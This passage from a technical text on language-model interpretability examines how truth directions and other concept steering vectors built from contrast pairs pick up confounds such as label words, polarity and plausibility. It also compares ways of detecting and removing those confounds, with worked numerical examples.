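If *t*_P fades in large models, it should cause the most trouble in small ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied 14 models with at most about three billion parameters, starting with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The basic data were 45 pairs of affirmative sentences, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", with the activation read at the full stop. Vicidomini subtracted the activations within each pair and took the dominant direction of the differences without centring them, so the result is related to the mean difference vector but not identical to it.

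On held-out pairs, this single axis had an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a linear probe that could use the whole activation. Choosing the best of 29 layers raises any such score. To measure this effect, Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, 200 times. The scores averaged 0.588, and none reached 0.938. The axis therefore carries a real signal, but not all of the signal available to the probe.

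The missing part might lie along a second direction. Vicidomini first added the next direction from the same differences, which gave an AUC of 0.931, slightly worse than one direction alone. Combining several layers changed the AUC by less than 0.02 either way. Measures based on the activation's length or angle in the plane of the two directions did no better than the single direction. None of these tests could have found the polarity direction, because every sentence was affirmative.

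The two-by-two design found an almost complete reversal. The affirmative axis had an AUC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while *t*_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between *t*_A and *t*_N was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees, close to the 120 in the worked example. The average did much better than that example would suggest, so true and false statements must have been far apart compared with the scatter along *t*_G.

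The choice between the mean of the differences and their dominant direction matters a great deal when a set mixes affirmative and negated pairs. In Vicidomini's mixed set, the dominant direction had a cosine of 0.959 with *t*_P and only 0.157 with *t*_G. If *t*_A and *t*_N are equally long and have a cosine of −0.415, *t*_P is about 1.6 times as long as *t*_G. The differences therefore vary most along *t*_P, but in a balanced set their mean is still *t*_G.

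### Isolating the general part or discarding information

On one reading, the balanced average isolates the general truth direction, *t*_G, and removes a component that only resembles truth. The transfer of *t*_G to new topics, other languages and role-play supports this reading. The share of *t*_G also grows in later layers, and it transfers better in more capable models, as we would expect if the model first represents an association between words and then computes whether the sentence is true.

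On the other reading, the average loses information about truth that is present in the activations in each context. Bürger and colleagues removed both *t*_G and *t*_P from the activations and found that true and false city statements were still linearly separable, although the remaining direction did not work on other topics. Vicidomini found that the AUC gap between the single axis and the full probe grew from 0.062 on one dataset of facts to 0.203 (0.638 versus 0.841) when two dissimilar datasets were mixed. A single axis has to fit both datasets at once, but the mixture also combined different sentence formats, which could account for part of the gap.

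In an earlier run on eight kinds of fact, the dominant direction of the whole pool had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for facts about continents alone, and it pointed the opposite way from the directions for facts about languages. Mixing topics doesn't guarantee a general vector if one topic has much larger differences than the others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports directions that work in every domain and, after removing them, finds others that are more accurate in their own domain than elsewhere.

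Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different uses. Losing a topic-specific direction matters only if the vector will be applied to that topic. The polarity direction is harder to classify. If we know that a statement is negated, we can use this direction to tell whether it is true. But if the direction reflects only association, a researcher who reverses it for negated statements is supplying a logical step that the model did not perform. That is acceptable for sorting statements into true and false, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the model represents the negated statement as false, or for detecting when a model outputs something it represents as untrue.

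### When several vectors serve better

Separate vectors are worth building when the directions differ by a wide angle, shown by low cosines between vectors from different templates, and the average separates true from false noticeably worse on held-out texts than each context's own vector. A wide angle alone isn't enough, since *t*_G had an AUC of 0.954 at 115 degrees. Bürger and colleagues found that using both *t*_G and *t*_P would allow much higher accuracy for Gemma-7B.

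A user of several vectors has to know which one applies. A linear classifier can't determine this from the two scores alone, even for a sentence with "not" in it, where the choice seems easy. The score along *t*_P has to change sign when the sentence is negated, so the classifier needs the product of that score and the polarity, or separate rules for affirmative and negated sentences.

Using several vectors also takes more data. If each needs 94 pairs, as in the earlier example, separate vectors for ten topics in two forms would need 1,880. That may be practical when the contexts are few and known in advance, such as requests in two languages. For texts of an unknown kind, the balanced average is safer, because a vector made for one context can reverse the answer in another, as the affirmative vector did on negated statements.

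## Finding and removing what the average leaves in

A researcher has to test directly for a confound that every contrast pair shares, because neither collecting more pairs nor leaving out one template at a time can expose it. If the confound is present, the researcher has to remove it without also removing the concept.

### Pairs that change only the suspected confound

A control pair changes the suspected confound and keeps the concept fixed. For the label word, the pair can be a question with no correct answer, such as "Shall we go for a walk?", followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. The mean activation difference over many such pairs estimates λ. For length, the two texts can be the same true statement with and without a filler word.

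The researcher then takes the cosine between the control vector and the concept's mean difference vector. A cosine of 0.3 means that 9% of the squared length of the concept's vector lies along the control direction. Noise in either vector lowers the measured cosine. If each vector has a cosine of 0.9 with its long-run mean, a true cosine of 0.5 is measured as about 0.4.

The cosine doesn't measure the size of the confound's effect, so it helps to score the control pairs with the concept vector too. If true and false texts differ by 4 in average score, and the "Yes" and "No" control texts differ by 3, then changing the label word moves the score three quarters as much as changing whether the text is true.

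The reverse test changes the concept and keeps the wording. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They inserted different doses into the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". Only the number changed, but activations along the emotion vectors varied with the dose, so the vectors respond to more than vocabulary. They may still respond to things other than the emotion.

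Control pairs miss any confound that nobody suspected. A high cosine can arise either because the confound entered through the concept pairs or because the model represents both properties along overlapping directions, which better-written pairs would not change.

### Randomly swapped labels

For this check, the researcher swaps the two members of each pair in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, recomputes the vector, and repeats this a few hundred times. The researcher should also redo every later step in each repetition, including the choice of layer, as in Vicidomini's test of the truth axis.

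Sets in which the two sides of randomly chosen pairs are swapped show what length or accuracy arises by chance. With 94 pairs whose individual differences have a cosine of 0.3 with their long-run mean *m*, the real average is about 1.05 times as long as *m*, and a swapped average is about 0.34 times as long. If the real average isn't longer than the swapped ones, it contains no detectable signal.

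This test does not detect a consistent confound. If the right answer is always "Yes", the real differences average to *v* + λ and the swapped ones average to nearly zero, even if λ is ten times as long as *v*.

In a balanced set, the check can instead make a good vector look like noise, because λ cancels exactly in the real average but only roughly after random swaps. With 16 pairs and a λ five times as long as *v*, the λ left over after the swaps is typically 1.25 times as long as *v*. Swapping exactly half of the "Yes" questions and half of the "No" questions restores the cancellation.

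### Output words and learned features

A model's last step multiplies the activation by a matrix that scores every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a concept vector by the same matrix shows which tokens the vector promotes. If a vector for truth mainly promotes "Yes" and "yes", the averaging has left the label word in it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" among the tokens that the "desperate" vector promoted most, and "grief" and "tears" among those that the "sad" vector promoted most. Two of the five tokens that the "sad" vector suppressed most contained an exclamation mark, which could be part of sadness or just how the model punctuates sad stories. Looking at these tokens reveals little about confounds that no single word expresses, such as length. It also reveals less about a vector from an early layer, which may act mostly through later layers.

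Another way to inspect a vector is to split it into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each input as a sum of a few of them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* trained one on difference vectors, with 16 directions and about four in use at a time. In one experiment, the positive texts were biomedical questions and answers (PubMedQA) and the negative texts were general instructions. The method kept directions for cell-signalling terms, medical treatment, and talk of research studies, among others. In Llama 3.1 8B, one direction amounted to frequent use of the word "patients".

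To compare the parts with the mean difference vector, the researchers steered the model on 128 unrelated instructions, had a language model name the most prominent concept that steering had added to each reply, and measured how similar these names were. For PubMedQA, the average similarity was 0.143 to 0.205 for the mean difference vector, depending on model and layer, and 0.329 to 0.455 for the parts. Language models had filtered the parts by choosing which directions to keep. Part of the gain came from this filter, since it also improved randomly chosen difference vectors.

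A mean difference vector can be consistent and still represent the wrong property. On a dataset of unsafe and safe replies, one such vector scored 0.504, above the 0.438 average of its parts, because at that layer it had narrowed from unsafe content in general to cyberattacks. An autoencoder also can't separate two properties that change together in every difference, so it can't detect a perfect confound.

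### Setting the concept against the confound

The most direct check uses texts that contain the concept without the confound, or the confound without the concept. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) does this for logical validity, where the confound is whether the conclusion is true in the real world. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. The paper uses 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), both valid and invalid, with true and false conclusions. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. The table gives the share of arguments that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct classified correctly.

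| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% |

When the model answers immediately, its accuracy is nearly perfect if an argument's validity matches the truth of its conclusion, and far lower if they conflict. Bertolazzi and colleagues summarise this as a content effect, the average of the two accuracy gaps. Here it is 0.348, on a scale where 0 means the truth of the conclusion has no influence on the model's answers and 1 means it fully determines them.

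These figures describe the model's answers, but researchers can test a vector on the same four cells. The classifier that always repeated Alice's opinion was right 80% of the time overall. Splitting its results by cell would show that it was right on every question Alice got right and wrong on all the rest. The test can reveal only confounds that the researcher has crossed with the concept, and some can't be crossed because no text has one without the other.

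### Rebalancing, subtracting and projecting

If the pairs can still change, the best remedy is to counterbalance the confound, which removes its average contribution and leaves the concept vector whole. If they can't, the researcher has to correct the vector itself. The usual correction is projection. With *u* a vector of length 1 along the confound's direction, estimated from control pairs, the corrected vector is

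*m*′ = *m* − (*m* · *u*) *u*

Projecting the confound's direction *u* out of the mean difference vector *m* removes everything in *m* that lies along *u*, including whatever the concept itself contributes there. Suppose the first of two axes is the confound's direction and the concept vector is (3, 4), which has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the confound. If unbalanced pairs add 6 along the confound's axis, the mean difference vector is (9, 4). The projection leaves (0, 4), which removes the concept's 3 along with the confound's 6.

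| Vector | Value | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference vector | (9, 4) | 0.87 |
| After projecting out the confound | (0, 4) | 0.80 |
| After rebalancing the pairs | (3, 4) | 1.00 |

Projection made the vector worse. It helps only when the confound adds more than about 10.7, roughly twice the concept's length. When the confound adds 20, the uncorrected vector is (23, 4), which has a cosine of 0.73 with the concept, and projection raises this to 0.80. The cosine after projection stays at 0.80 however large the confound is, because it depends only on the overlap between the concept and confound directions.

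| Cosine between concept and confound | Highest cosine with the concept after projection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |

Subtracting the control vector at its measured length, instead of deleting its whole direction, would remove only (6, 0) and recover (3, 4). But this works only if the confound has the same effect in both sets of pairs. If the confound measures 12 in the control pairs, the result is (−3, 4), whose cosine with (3, 4) is only 0.28. Projection is safer when the size of the confound is uncertain and its overlap with the concept is small.

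Removing a component from a steering vector can weaken its effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took steering vectors averaged over the tokens of finished answers and projected out a direction linked to the point where the model begins to carry out the target behaviour. Steering became consistently weaker. Whether such a component is a confound or part of the concept depends on what the vector is for.

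### Removing components that nobody has named

Projecting out a confound requires knowing its direction, which we don't have for confounds we don't suspect. The method of Xenos and colleagues instead looks for what a concept shares with other concepts. It measures how widely each concept's activations scatter, in every direction, around the average of all the concepts' means. It then subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts from the target concept's scatter, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in the directions where the most scatter remains.

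In their experiment with a planted topic, this method reduced the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071. The steering score recovered to 0.543, nearly as high as after deleting the known topic direction. The method used concept labels but no topic labels.

On the full AxBench comparison, the method beat the plain difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points on the 0-to-2 scale across three models. Part of this gain depends on tuning, since the method scored 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B with settings tuned for each concept and 0.61 with the same settings for every concept. The criterion also cannot distinguish the concept from a confound that varies only in the target's own texts.

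Other researchers project out the main directions of variation in neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each emotion on the same 100 topics, so that topics largely cancel when they subtract the mean over all emotions. Things unrelated to emotion still sometimes activated the resulting vectors. The researchers therefore ran principal component analysis on activations from emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough top components to explain 50% of the variance, and projected these out of the vectors.

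The correction smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but their main findings held without it. They add that some confounds from the stories probably remain. Neutral transcripts can show how topic and style vary in neutral text, but not a habit that appears only in emotional stories.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applied the same method to two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. Forty texts can define at most 39 components, so the projection affects only a small part of a space with thousands of dimensions. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 250 neutral stories and tested the vectors on 40 held-out stories for each of 23 emotions. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, where chance would give 12th. Without a comparison to the unprojected vectors, this result doesn't show how much the projection contributed.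 The paper also cautions that the test doesn't make the vectors a ground-truth measure of human emotion.

### A baseline of unrelated words

Some concepts, such as "aquariums", have no opposite to pair them with. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, needed vectors for many such words to test whether Claude models can report a concept that a researcher has added to their activations. Contrast pairs were hard to standardise, because different models may represent different concepts at different tokens of the same prompt. The method has four steps:

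1. Put a word into the request "Tell me about {word}", always in lower case.
2. Record the activation at the colon just before the model's reply.
3. Average these activations over 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "laughter" and "galaxies".
4. Subtract the average from the activation on each of 50 other words, such as "trumpets" or "secrecy".

The subtraction cancels the wording of the request, the chat format and the position, along with whatever the baseline words have in common. Most of those words are plural nouns for everyday things, so a vector for "Marie Curie" built against this list would contain everything that distinguishes people's names from plural nouns, as well as what is particular to her. Averaging 100 words keeps the error in the baseline small, but the interaction between the concept word and the request remains because there is only one request.

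Lindsey points out that the vector also has no meaningful negative, because the other side of the subtraction is an average of many words. One control tested whether the vectors still pushed the model towards agreement. Adding them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, didn't make the model say "yes" more often. Another control used random vectors, which had to be much longer than the concept vectors before Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing anything. Even then, it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

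Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, adopted the baseline so that artefacts of particular prompts would not mix with the concept. For a word *w*,

vector(*w*) = activation(*w*) − average activation over the 100 baseline words

They changed the user's message to the word alone. They also switched to averaging the activation over the word's own tokens, because in early layers the model hasn't yet passed information about the word to later positions.

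The shared part of the activations must be subtracted before taking cosines, because it can make unrelated words look similar. Suppose every word's activation has a shared part of length 10 and its own part of length 2, which is at right angles to the shared part and to the other words' own parts. Two unrelated words then have a cosine of 0.96, which drops to 0 once the shared part is subtracted.

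Wybitul and colleagues also checked the vectors using images. For each concept, they adjusted the pixels of an image until its activation in Gemma 3 4B pointed the same way as the word's vector, then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. At layer 1, with a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals. An artefact of the text prompt would be unlikely to produce a picture of the right animal. Without hints, only the animal images were reliably recognisable.

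Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, read activations after the concept instead of on it. Their prompt names a concept to remember, then continues with the same sentence about Paris every time. They read the activations on that sentence, so the tokens being read are always the same, and subtract the average for each position. They tested this on 500 ordinary words, splitting each into two pieces (such as "air" and "port") and comparing the resulting vector with reference directions for all 500. The best match was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases across five models, while methods based on the pieces reached at most 66.8%.

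A baseline can also be less of a correction than it seems. When no matched counterpart exists, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) subtracts the mean over the whole dataset from the mean over the examples that show a behaviour. If a share *p* of the dataset shows it, the result is

mean(with) − mean(all) = (1 − *p*) × [mean(with) − mean(without)]

Shortening the difference of group means leaves every confound in the same proportion. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) subtracts the average activation on neutral prompts from both groups before comparing them. That average would cancel in a plain difference of means, so subtracting it can matter only because a later step treats the groups unequally, for example by weighting each prompt by how strongly it relates to a concept.

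### Overlaps that come from the model

We can't tell from any of these corrections whether the confound's direction also belongs to the concept. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity vector from syllogisms and a plausibility vector from a separate task, in which the model classified single statements as true or false. In the later layers, where adding either vector flipped most of the model's verdicts, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.48 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B.

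Two control concepts in similar prompts had much lower cosines with validity. One was whether a term is broader or narrower than another, using the same vocabulary (0.10 to 0.13), and the other was whether a request is harmless (−0.12 to −0.17). The shared format and vocabulary therefore don't explain the overlap.

Unbalanced groups might help explain the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions. The researchers sorted the syllogisms by the model's own verdicts, which depend on plausibility. If the model errs at the rates in the table above and 42% of the arguments are valid, as in the dataset, then about 70% of the arguments it calls valid have true conclusions, against 35% of those it calls invalid. The validity vector then includes 0.35 times the effect of plausibility. If the two directions were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this imbalance alone would give them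 a cosine of 0.33.

Step-by-step reasoning makes it possible to check this explanation, because it cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, leaving the groups nearly balanced. By the same arithmetic, the cosine in the larger model should have fallen to about 0.10. But across all ten models in the study, the overlap didn't differ significantly with and without step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.625), so most of it must come from something else.

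The answer words may also explain some of the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors. The activation comes from the last token before the answer, when the model is about to write "valid" or "true", and both words express approval. The answers in the two control tasks don't correspond as closely. In the later layers, adding the plausibility vector flipped verdicts about validity, and adding the validity vector flipped verdicts about plausibility, but this would also happen if both vectors simply made approving answers more likely. Replacing the words with letters, and balancing which letter stands for which answer, would show whether the words are responsible.

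One result suggests a deeper overlap. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a cosine higher by 0.1 was associated with a content effect higher by about 0.06, with prompting style held constant. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so a model rarely encounters one property without the other.

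If that is right, rewriting the pairs would not separate the vectors. A researcher could compute the validity vector from correct labels, with true and false conclusions equally common in both groups, and still find a high cosine with plausibility. If that cosine were 0.6, projecting plausibility out would leave a vector with a cosine of at most 0.8 with the model's own validity direction. The projected vector may still suit a detector that has to ignore plausibility, but it no longer matches how the model represents validity.

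Bertolazzi and colleagues corrected the model's behaviour instead. They subtracted the mean activation on all plausibility prompts from the mean on all validity prompts, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations while it judged arguments. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. They chose the layer and multiplier based on how well each worked, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the differences between activations at that layer, so the validity and plausibility directions there overlap as much as before.
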